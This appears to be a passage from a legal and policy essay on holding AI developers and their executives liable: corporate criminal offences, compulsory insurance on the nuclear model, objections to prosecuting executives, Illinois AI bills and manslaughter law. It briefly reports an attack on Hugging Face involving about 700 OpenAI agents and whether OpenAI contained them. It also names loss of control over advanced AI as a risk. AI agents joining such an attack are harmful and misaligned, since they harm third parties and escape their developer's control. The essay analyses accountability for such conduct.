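To convict a company of a crime, a prosecutor usually has to find a person who committed it. In the United States, a company is responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and for the company's benefit. Under English law, the person who committed the crime must usually be a senior manager acting within their authority. An AI system is neither an employee nor a senior manager. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) call cases "Hard AI Crimes" when a machine in effect commits a crime and no identifiable person is culpable. They decide against punishing the AI system itself and prefer modest changes to the criminal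 law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes changing the rule about whose conduct counts as the company's. As Slabe describes the proposal, if a firm controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law would treat the system's conduct as the firm's own, in effect as if the system were an employee. Prosecutors could then charge the firm with existing crimes, and courts would infer the guilty state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

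Slabe would instead create a new crime, modelled on the UK's offence of failing to prevent fraud in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A prosecutor has to prove that someone associated with a large organization committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organization is then guilty unless it shows, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Parliament had already created similar offences for bribery and tax evasion.

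In Slabe's version for AI, the prosecutor must prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the company developed and deployed the system. The company has a defence if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe calls this, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. He puts the burden on the company because the company has the evidence.

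Slabe gives three reasons for preferring this offence to Diamantis's rule. If the AI system's acts count as the company's, the quality of the company's safeguards does not affect whether it is guilty. An AI system also has no state of mind, and it may be difficult to prove a pattern of conduct from which to infer one. Finally, under Diamantis's rule a prosecutor would have to show that the system's behaviour meets the definition of an existing crime, whereas Slabe's offence requires only the harm and its connection to the company's system.

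The two proposals would treat the attack on Hugging Face differently. Slabe cites an investigation by the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. Under Diamantis's rule, a court would have to infer intent or some other mental state from what those agents did. Under Slabe's offence, the trial would mostly be about whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps to contain them. The company could not object that it was only running an internal test, because Slabe defines deployment to include internal use. But he leaves the harm threshold to the legislature, so it is unclear whether this attack would have met it.

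Slabe's defence treats a careful developer better than Weil's strict liability does. But it doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, because a criminal fine comes out of the same limited assets as damages. A court order to withdraw a model would still work against a company that could not pay, provided there was time to issue it after the first serious failure.

### Whether the penalty reaches the person who decided

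Company liability relies on someone inside the company to discipline the wrongdoer. A manager can discipline a salesman who breaks the law, and the board can discipline a chief executive who approves a dangerous release. But if a founder controls the board, there may be nobody inside the company who can discipline the founder.

Arlen and Kraakman assume that companies enforce the rules in whatever way maximizes profit. They consider this reasonable where the shareholders run the business themselves, and cite a study that found more than 95 per cent of companies convicted in US federal courts between 1984 and 1988 had only a small group of owners. The leaders of a large public company, by contrast, bear much of the cost of preventing misconduct but do not directly bear the company's liability. Arlen and Kraakman think such managers still care enough about profits for company liability to work,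 though less well, and they accept that the law may also need to give individuals incentives.

Even a small shareholding can align an executive's interests with the company's. An executive with 2 per cent of the company bears only 2 per cent of a fine, but also receives only 2 per cent of the gain from the conduct that led to it. If the release is a bad bet for a company that can pay in full, it is a bad bet for the executive too. This may not hold when the executive's pay depends on something else, such as a cash bonus for releasing on time. Stock options have a similar effect because they gain value when the share price rises but cannot fall below zero. An executive who expects to sell their shares before anything goes wrong also has little to lose.

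Slabe argues that convicting the company also harms its officers' careers and reputations. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence of how much this matters to them. He does not object to personal punishment in general. As a policy adviser in Australia, he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences under which officers could face up to 25 years in prison.

Some writers on AI safety think strict liability would be a mistake in criminal and civil law. Prosecutors don't need it against someone who deliberately uses AI to cause harm, because they can prove intent. If a developer honestly believed its system was safe, the fault might lie with the developer, the business that deployed the system, a user or nobody, and a strict criminal offence would convict regardless of fault. In civil law, these critics doubt that strict liability would stop companies from pursuing something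 as profitable as advanced AI. They accept that it might make developers more careful, but expect a demanding duty of care to do the same. They would hold developers liable only if they were at fault, but require them to prove they weren't, as the law already does for airlines after some accidents.

Nobody yet knows which precautions would make the most advanced systems safe, so under any fault standard a developer might prove that it followed every accepted practice and still have released something very dangerous. Weil's strict liability gives that developer a reason to wait, as long as it expects smaller failures to come first and has the money to pay for them. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe, there may be no company left to sue or convict. Weil accepts that if early warnings are unlikely, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they do new drugs.

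## The argument for letting insurers police the risk

Insurers could do some of the pre-release checking of AI systems that Weil would otherwise leave to governments. If a developer had to insure against the harm its products might do to other people, an insurer with its own money at stake would have to examine those products. This insurance covers the company's liability to its victims, so it is separate from directors' and officers' insurance.

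A developer whose insurer will pay for a disaster has less reason to take care to avoid one, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurance therefore makes a company safer only if the insurer prevents more harm than the cover encourages. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this a "net regulatory effect" and tries to work out when it occurs. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

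### How an insurer changes what a company does

Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of cover for a new model. The insurer has to estimate how likely a claim is, so it asks for test results and perhaps hires outsiders to attack the model. If it puts the chance of a full claim at 2 per cent a year, it has to charge at least $20 million a year. If better security would halve that chance, the insurer can offer to cut the premium by $10 million, which gives the developer a reason to buy the security if it costs less than that.

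The premium is due every year, whether or not there is an accident. Trout thinks this matters because managers usually hold their posts for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter, so a very rare accident will probably happen after they have left. A higher premium brings some of the cost forward to the managers making the decision now.

Pricing by risk works only if the insurer can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. An insurer that can't tell them apart can still set conditions. Some cyber insurers, for example, require customers to use multi-factor authentication. An insurer can also make the developer pay the first part of any loss, inspect its operations during the policy, and refuse to pay if the developer broke the terms. Refusing to pay is a poor fit for liability insurance, because it may also leave victims uncompensated.

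The insurer's strongest move is to refuse cover. A developer can still release the model uninsured if insurance is optional, but if the law makes insurance a condition of release, a refusal has the same effect as a regulator's ban.

Insurers also pay for safety research. In 1894 American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory wrote safety standards and certified products against them, and electrical codes came to require certified equipment. Car insurers later funded crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Insurers have a reason to reduce risk even though it brings them customers. Once an insurer has sold a policy, every accident it prevents saves it money, and cheaper cover attracts more buyers.

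### When insurers reduce harm

Insurers have often failed to do any of this. Trout concludes from successes and failures documented by other researchers that insurers try hardest with large commercial customers and large policies. People in the industry told him that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their policyholders own, do best. It also helps if one insurer dominates the market. Otherwise, an insurer that pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a rival that has spent nothing on safety and offers a lower premium.

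The liability rule matters too, because an insurer can cut its payouts either by preventing harm or by making harm harder to prove. Trout cites the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damning information about customers' failures. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covers a whole industry might prefer safety standards to stay low, since courts tend to judge carelessness against normal practice. Strict liability removes most of these opportunities to cut payouts without preventing harm, which is a reason to choose Weil's rule over the negligence rule Ramakrishnan prefers.

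The evidence from pollution insurance fits this account fairly well. Cover for rare, severe accidents, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, appears to have made companies more careful. For frequent minor pollution, the studies Trout cites found at best a weak benefit, and in some cases more pollution.

An insurer also has to get the odds roughly right. Trout looks at how insurers priced four kinds of catastrophe:

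| Risk | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report had said once in 20,000. A later analysis of actual events found the insurers closer to the truth. |
| Cyberattacks | The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but cyber insurers' losses that year came to only 32.4 per cent of premiums. |
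| Pandemics | Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers covering interruptions to business had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. |
| Terrorism | Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then withdrew the cover or raised its price sharply. |

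Trout thinks insurers price the dangers they have foreseen reasonably well, even when the numbers are uncertain, but do very badly with the rest. He adds that governments and markets were no better at foreseeing the September 11 attacks or the COVID-19 lockdowns. The cyber result is less impressive than it looks, because cyber policies often exclude the worst scenarios or pay only a small amount for them.

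The risks of advanced AI are hard to price because people have thought of many possible disasters but have almost no record of losses. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell one developer's risk from another's. Trout accepts that this would be hard, but replies that even a crude premium based on the size of a developer's operations would make rapid expansion more expensive. That might slow the whole industry, but it would not reward a careful developer over a careless one of the same size, which is most of what an insurer would need to do to replace a regulator.

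### The nuclear model

American nuclear power has the best-developed example of compulsory catastrophe insurance. In the 1950s electric utilities would not build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires reactor owners to carry insurance and limits their liability to the public after an accident.

The Act now works in layers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The owner of each site buys as much private liability insurance as is available, currently $500 million. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owners of all 95 participating reactors contribute equally, wherever the accident happened.

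| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Contributions after the accident | Owners of all 95 reactors, up to about $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 per cent on those contributions | The same owners | About $0.75 billion |
| Limit of the industry's liability | | About $16.3 billion |

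Congress would have to approve any payment to victims beyond that limit, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Owners' contributions are capped at $24.7 million per reactor in a year, and at that rate the full amount would take nearly seven years to collect.

In return for the limit, reactor owners accept all liability for damage to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Victims therefore do not have to prove who was careless. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. No American accident has used up the first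 layer.

The case that this arrangement also improves safety rests largely on American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that sells the first layer. According to Trout, the pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adds a surcharge to the premium of any plant its inspectors rate poorly. Those ratings tend to agree with the regulator's own reports and with a safety index kept by an industry body. This is good evidence that the inspectors can recognize a badly run plant, but much weaker evidence that the surcharges made plants safer, because the regulator and the industry body were pressing the same plants to improve. The surcharges are also small compared with a reactor's other costs, as the average premium for a whole site in 2025 was about $1.5 million.

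Critics of the Act call the limit a subsidy, because reactor owners do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that American owners would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) observe that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself.

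The owner's own stake is smaller still. A company with one reactor would contribute at most $165.9 million towards the public's losses from its own accident, about 1 per cent of the $16.3 billion. It would also lose the reactor, which is probably the bigger deterrent. The shared contributions do give each owner a reason to monitor the others, since it stands to pay for their mistakes.

Both readings of the record could be right. An owner has good financial reasons to avoid accidents, but no more reason to avoid a $90 billion accident than a $16 billion one. Trout suspects that this makes little difference if the limit is high enough, because beyond some point companies probably don't take more precautions as the potential damage grows. He is right if the same precautions prevent both accidents, but the limit does more harm if the largest accidents need precautions of their own, as they may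 with AI.

### Whether insurance would change a large developer's decisions

The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that it helps with judgment-proof companies, which can't pay the damages they owe. To test whether frontier developers fit that description, Trout estimated that private insurers could cover a single company for at most about $20 billion, then asked which developers a liability of that size would bankrupt.

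Using figures from mid-2025, he found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, which was valued at $300 billion but losing billions a year, and about Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion. Both have grown enormously since, so $20 billion is now much less likely to bankrupt either.

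Trout was surprised to conclude that a lack of assets was not the industry's main problem. But he chose $20 billion for his test because insurers could pay that much, and an AI disaster could cost far more. The test therefore shows only that insurance would add little to what the largest developers can already pay, not that they could pay for a catastrophe.

In the earlier example, a $50 billion company gains $2 billion by releasing early but takes on a 2 per cent chance of a $200 billion disaster. Suppose the law requires it to carry $20 billion of cover, and the insurer prices the risk exactly. Releasing early adds 2 per cent of $20 billion, or $400 million, to the premium. The company also faces an expected loss of $1 billion, which is 2 per cent of its own $50 billion, because the uninsured damage would still wipe it out. The total of $1.4 billion is less than the $2 billion gain, so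 the release goes ahead. The premium would stop it only if the company had to carry more than $50 billion of cover, well over twice what Trout thinks insurers could provide.

Insurers would probably charge more than the expected loss to cover such an uncertain risk, which would help a little. Refusing to insure it would help much more, because that would stop the release however much the company stood to gain.

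Trout puts more weight on problems other than money. Developers are racing for a market that their leaders describe as decisive for humanity's future. Each pays the full cost of its safety research while its rivals share the benefit, and one company's accident could ruin the reputation of all of them. Start-up founders also tend to be overconfident. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently even if their companies had to keep $80 billion in cash to cover an accident. That is only a guess, but if he is right, an insurance premium would not change their behaviour much either, and insurers would have to rely mostly on inspections and their power to refuse cover.

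Trout's proposed law would apply only to the few most advanced developers and to named catastrophes. Each developer would need perhaps $2 billion or more of cover, with none of the usual exclusions, and could not meet the requirement through a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout expects ordinary insurers to balk at policies much above $500 million, so he would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer. If they failed to, he would threaten to make the insurance industry create a joint pool like the nuclear one.

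Insurers told him they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the amount covered each year for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. An average nuclear site pays about 0.3 per cent a year for its $500 million of cover.

### What insurers will cover today

The insurance market is a long way from this. In October 2025 Reuters relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One of the newspaper's sources said the figure was significantly lower, and all of them agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI would need for the lawsuits it might face. Anthropic had by then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case, five times the higher estimate of OpenAI's cover. An executive at Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, said that insurers generally lacked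 "enough capacity" for companies that build AI models.

According to the same report, OpenAI had considered insuring itself by setting aside investors' money, and had discussed creating a captive insurer. Either approach could help pay victims, but without the outside scrutiny that makes insurance attractive as a form of regulation. A captive belongs to the company it is supposed to check, so it would have trouble refusing to cover a product its owner wanted to release.

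Insurers have begun to pull back from covering businesses that use AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI to general liability policies, which normally pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. Several large insurers have also written their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of the forms filed, Trout and colleagues report. As of March 2026, however, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents still came from older policies that do not mention AI. Insurers cannot price or inspect for risks they do not know they are covering.

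The new exclusions mostly affect ordinary accidents. Policies already tended to exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, warlike acts and radiological harm, which rules out cover for many of the catastrophes people fear from AI. As of July 2026, a few specialist insurers sell policies written for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues, who include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, believe insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if the industry shares data on incidents and agrees on standards.

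They also accept that private insurance has limits, and estimate that insurers could just about absorb disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Beyond that are what they call "societal-scale" risks, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, an attack with biological weapons, or the loss of control over an advanced AI system. Insurers also rely on most of their customers not having an accident at the same time, but three companies supply the AI models behind more than 80 per cent of business use, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once.

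Trout and colleagues suggest covering these larger risks in layers, as is done for nuclear power. Private insurers would cover the first losses, a mutual owned by the developers would provide further cover, and the government would cover any losses beyond that. The government's layer could weaken developers' incentive to reduce risk unless each paid for it according to the risk it posed. The federal terrorism insurance programme, which Trout and colleagues describe as a straight subsidy, appears to have created moral hazard.

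### What this would mean for executives

Under this approach, the chief executive who read the memo about a 2 per cent risk would have had to show it to an insurer. The insurer could have demanded the three extra months of testing, and without cover the company could not lawfully have released the product. Nobody would need to prove afterwards what the executive knew, and the insurance requirement could restrain a founder who was not afraid of prison. Insurers may also consider how a company is run as well as what it makes. Kierans and colleagues cite research in the nuclear industry that found insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators on their governance, not only on whether they meet the legal minimum.

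An executive could defeat this oversight by hiding evidence of a risk, since an insurer can only price the risks it finds. The insurer's staff may also have poor incentives, because an underwriter who charges too little to cover a rare disaster wins business now and will probably have left before any claim arrives.

Insurance gives executives no reason to be careful if nobody will sell it, or if the government pays without charging for the risk. For example, the Department of Energy covers all the liability of the private contractors that run nuclear facilities for it, up to $16.6 billion per accident. Because the contractors don't pay these claims themselves, they have little financial reason to prevent such accidents, so Congress lets the department penalize them for safety violations. Their directors and employees can also face criminal penalties if they "knowingly and willfully" break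 nuclear safety rules, even if no accident follows.

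## The argument against personal liability

Some opponents of personal liability would punish individuals only for harm they intended, so they would reject a penalty even for knowingly breaking a safety rule. Much of their argument is a prediction about how frightened people behave, and some supporters of prosecuting executives accept parts of it.

### Blame without the benefit

An executive who approves a useful product gets only a small part of its value, while customers and the public get most of it. But if the product causes a disaster, the executive serves the whole of any prison sentence. Executives may therefore turn down risks that are worth taking.

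Suppose a release would bring the public $3 billion in benefits but carry a 1 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the public gains $2 billion on average. The executive who must approve the release would earn a $100,000 bonus. If a disaster always led to that executive's conviction, many executives would refuse to run a 1 per cent risk of prison for that bonus, and the public would lose a product it ought to have.

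Slabe has a similar worry about strict liability for companies. Strict liability usually applies to activities with a narrow benefit, such as transporting nuclear waste, where society loses little if some of the activity is deterred. AI has far more uses, so he thinks a rule that convicts careful developers along with negligent ones "deters some of the work we want".

The objection is much weaker if a conviction requires fault. An executive could then take the precautions the law required and approve the release, provided courts can tell careful people from careless ones. The objection also applies poorly to founders. As the earlier release example showed, the threat of prison can frighten a salaried manager but barely affect a founder, so the same law could deter a manager from a good release without stopping a founder from making a bad one.

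### Judging by hindsight

There is no consensus on how much testing a frontier model needs. A jury deciding whether an executive was grossly negligent would have to settle that question after a disaster, knowing how the executive's decision turned out.

Knowing the outcome strongly affects how people judge a decision about safety. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent thought it should. Other participants heard that the city had declined the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57 per cent of them found the city negligent. Telling people to guard against hindsight made little difference.

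Weil wants developers to bear more liability, but he agrees that the standards are unsettled. According to PPC Land (2026), he told Politico that scientists have a reasonably clear idea of which rules prevent nuclear disasters but have no comparable consensus about AI.

One reply is to judge executives against a standard their own company wrote beforehand. Illinois's AI safety law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The framework must set out the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what the developer will do about them. If a legislature made it an offence to knowingly release, without the promised safeguards, a model that had crossed a threshold, a jury would not have to guess what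 a reasonable developer would have done. But the developer writes the framework and could set the thresholds high. SB 315 also requires an annual outside audit, but the auditor mainly checks whether the developer complied with the law, so a lenient framework might pass.

### Warnings that nobody writes down

In the hypothetical case, the memo is the best evidence against the chief executive who read it. Opponents of personal liability expect other managers to respond by asking for bad news by phone, or by making it clear that they would rather not hear it. They also expect engineers who fear prosecution themselves to stop reporting near misses, so the company would lose information it needs to prevent the next accident.

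Airlines have long faced this problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, responded in 1975 by offering limited immunity to people who reported incidents. Pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names, and the regulator's rules forbid it to use the reports in enforcement. A pilot who files a report within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty for an inadvertent violation. The protection does not cover accidents,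 crimes or deliberate violations.

Denmark offers some evidence that people report more safety incidents when they are protected from punishment. Its air traffic controllers used to file about 15 incident reports a year. A 2001 law gave them confidentiality and immunity from punishment, and they filed more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so immunity cannot explain the whole increase, and more reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. But a sixtyfold rise would be surprising if controllers had still expected punishment.

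The risk that liability will discourage safety reports is a good reason to protect people who report dangers, but a poor reason to protect an executive who ignores a report, since even aviation does not excuse deliberate violations. A legislature could forbid prosecutors to use a safety report against the engineer who wrote it, while letting them use it against the chief executive who overrode it. The chief executive would still have an incentive to discourage such reports, and the rule of wilful blindness only partly removes that incentive.

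SB 315 tries to encourage warnings by protecting staff. Developers may not retaliate against covered employees who disclose violations, and large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But Illinois also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to a state agency and to the attorney general, the only official who can sue them under the law. American pilots distrusted a similar arrangement, and aviation instead separated reporting from enforcement.

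### Who takes the blame, and who takes the job

Opponents of personal liability expect the blame to fall on whoever was closest to the failure. A prosecutor will probably start with the documents, where most of the names belong to engineers, safety officers and the middle managers who signed the forms. The people who set the deadline and the budget may have written nothing down. If one of the named employees is charged, the company can call the disaster that person's mistake and leave in place the pressure that caused it. Past prosecutions are the best evidence of how often this happens.

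Who is liable depends on how the law is worded. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, for example, a product manager could owe damages while the directors who demanded a fast release owed nothing. A legislature could avoid this by holding liable whoever has the power to stop a release, and by requiring the company to name that person. Illinois requires large developers to name points of contact, but a contact may have no authority. Even under a better rule, a founder could give the title to a subordinate and keep making the real decisions.

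A safety officer who expects to become the scapegoat may not take the job. Careful people are probably more afraid of prison than reckless people are, so the threat could leave dangerous posts to those who worry least. Higher pay would only partly solve this, because it attracts risk-takers too. Requiring proof of fault is a better solution, because it should frighten careless candidates more than careful ones. Careful candidates might also insist on a larger testing budget or written authority to halt a release before they accept, which would make the company safer.

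Companies could leave too, by moving development to a country with less strict laws. A state can limit this by applying its rules to everyone who sells there. Lawmakers estimate that Illinois, California and New York make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*, and few developers would give up that many customers. But control over market access gives a state less power over individuals, since it could not imprison an executive who lives abroad unless another country extradited them. A model trained overseas could also cause a catastrophe in Illinois without being on sale there.

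### Prosecution for political ends

Opponents also fear that officials would bring charges for their own ends. Even Baker predicts that after a major incident, President Trump's attorney general would probably start a prosecution "in pursuit of a payoff for dropping the case". This is speculation about one administration, but any government that can jail executives can use the threat to get something else from them. Threatening executives may work better than threatening the company, because executives can try to buy their freedom with the shareholders' money.

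Baker replies that state prosecutors and private lawsuits would remain. State officials are interested, and Slabe reports that Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026, after 15 states had demanded records and tighter controls. But voters elect the attorney general in most states, and charging an unpopular chief executive could help a campaign. Letting more prosecutors bring charges therefore increases the risk that some will misuse that power.

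Sparing executives from prosecution would remove only one of the ways a government can put pressure on a company. Others include withholding contracts or export licences. A narrowly written offence would be a better safeguard, because a baseless charge is easier to recognize when the statute specifies what the executive must have done.

### The Illinois bill that would have protected developers

Opponents of personal liability usually say that the company will still have to pay. In February 2026 the Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which would have removed much of the company's liability as well. The bill would have protected any "person or organization" that had trained a frontier model or started to. That mainly means companies, though an executive who ordered a training run might try to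 claim the protection too.

The bill covers "critical harm", which it defines as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. Either someone made or used a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon, or the model itself, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

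The developer would not be liable for such harm if it met these conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- When it released the model, it published a report summarizing its safety tests.

The developer could redact trade secrets from both documents. It would need neither document if it did not reasonably foresee that the new model's abilities or risks would differ materially from those of a model it had already evaluated.

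These terms would protect a careless developer from negligence claims when the harm is greatest. Suppose an AI company's chief executive leaves a safety memo unread, and the model then causes 500 deaths in one of the ways the bill covers. If that was merely negligent, and the company had published its documents and followed its protocol, the families would have no claim against it. If the same carelessness had harmed only 90 people and caused little property damage, they could have sued for negligence.

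OpenAI testified in favour of the bill, which Cunningham had called "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. In April a company spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for OpenAI, warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and wanted state laws to lead towards a federal standard, according to PPC Land. Her argument for uniform rules is reasonable, but a uniform rule could just as well make developers liable for negligence.

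Weil told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, added that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on state of mind. Anthropic also opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the protection, since a reckless developer would have remained liable.

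Charlie Bullock of LawAI suggested compulsory insurance as a better step. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90 per cent of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Its question described a broader exemption than the one in the bill, which covered only some claims.

Cunningham himself said in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief. In May, OpenAI's Niedermeyer told the state senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" and that the company had not addressed it in its testimony, Transformer reports. The bill never reached a vote. On 22 May the senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to its official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

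OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, which passed with only five senators voting against it. Levi and colleagues explain that its civil penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for such companies, so their support is weak evidence that they would accept prison terms for executives. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has since proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

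### Which objections survive proof of fault

In the online discussion *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one participant compares the developer to a dog owner. The owner should pay if the dog bites someone, but the participant finds it "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as if they had bitten the victim on purpose. This is a good objection to punishment without fault, but it does not excuse an owner who knew the dog was savage and let it loose. The arguments that liability over-deters executives and drives away careful candidates are limited in the same way, because both depend on careful people expecting punishment.

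The same discussion includes the reply that chief executives rarely go to prison, even when courts convict their companies. But a threat that is rarely carried out may not deter anyone, and jailing even a few blameless people would still be unfair. American courts share some of this concern. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties, and presumes that a crime requires fault when the penalties are severe.

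Requiring proof of fault does not solve the problem of vagueness, and may make it worse. Under a gross negligence rule, the jury must decide how careful the executive should have been, a judgment that hindsight can distort and that a no-fault rule does not require. An offence of knowingly breaking a written rule largely avoids this difficulty.

Executives also have more reason to fear written warnings when the prosecutor has to prove knowledge or recklessness, because a missing memo could mean an acquittal. If they are liable whatever they knew, ignorance does not protect them, and a warning may help them avoid the disaster. Requiring fault therefore protects careful executives but gives careless ones a reason to keep warnings off paper.

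Scapegoating, relocation and political misuse can arise under any form of personal liability. Requiring proof of fault gives an innocent executive a better chance at trial, but an official who wants a payoff may be able to get it just by threatening a trial.

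## Whether criminal law can reach a decision to run a risk

In the hypothetical case, the chief executive read that the product had a 2 per cent chance of killing about 500 people and released it anyway. A prosecutor who wanted to charge the executive today would have to use offences that lawmakers and judges developed for other purposes. Which offences might fit depends first on whether anyone has died.

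### Manslaughter

American states differ in how they define manslaughter. Under the Model Penal Code, killing someone recklessly is manslaughter, and killing someone through criminal negligence is the lesser crime of negligent homicide. In California, criminal negligence is enough for involuntary manslaughter, which carries up to four years in prison. A prosecutor using the Code's definitions would have to prove that the executive's decision caused the deaths and that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable.

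The Code gives no percentage for "substantial". The Colorado Supreme Court considered the word in *People v. Hall* (2000), a case about a skier who lost control at high speed and killed another man on the slope. Two lower courts had dismissed the manslaughter charge because they thought skiing like that was unlikely to kill anyone. The Supreme Court reinstated it, holding that a risk can be substantial even when the chance of death is well below 50 per cent, and that the seriousness of the harm counts as well as its likelihood. A jury may therefore find a 1 per cent risk substantial, but does not have to.

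A homicide charge concerns the risk that someone will die, which is 2 per cent here whether the failure would kill one person or 500. The number of potential victims counts only towards the seriousness of the risk. But a high chance of death is not enough for guilt. A carmaker that sells a million ordinary cars is practically certain that some will be in fatal crashes, and prosecutors don't charge it with manslaughter, because the benefits of cars justify the risk.

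Whether the chief executive's risk was justifiable therefore depends on what early release achieved. At $10 million per life, the ten expected deaths amount to a loss of $100 million, so skipping the tests to avoid losing $30 million in sales would be hard to defend. But if the product were a medical device that saves 20 lives a month, 60 people would die during a three-month delay meant to avoid ten expected deaths. Releasing it early could then be right even if the disaster happened.

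The jury decides whether the benefits justified the risk, so an executive who sincerely overestimated them could still be guilty. An AI developer might argue that its model would speed up medical research, but it would need some evidence that a three-month delay would have led to deaths. It might also argue that a less careful rival was about to release something similar. If juries accepted that argument, every competing developer could use the others as an excuse.

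An executive's general warnings about AI are weaker evidence than the memo. Just Security concludes from past cases that criminal liability may depend on how predictable the specific harm was and how the defendant responded to warning signs. An executive who has often said in public that AI could be dangerous has shown awareness of a broad risk, but not of a particular fault in next month's release.

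In England the most likely charge is gross negligence manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the defendant noticed the risk. In *R v Broughton* (2020), the Court of Appeal set out what the prosecutor does have to prove:

- The defendant owed the victim a duty of care and negligently breached it.
- At the time of the breach there was a serious and obvious risk of death, which a reasonable person would have foreseen.
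- The breach caused the death or contributed to it more than minimally.
- The conduct was bad enough to deserve criminal punishment.

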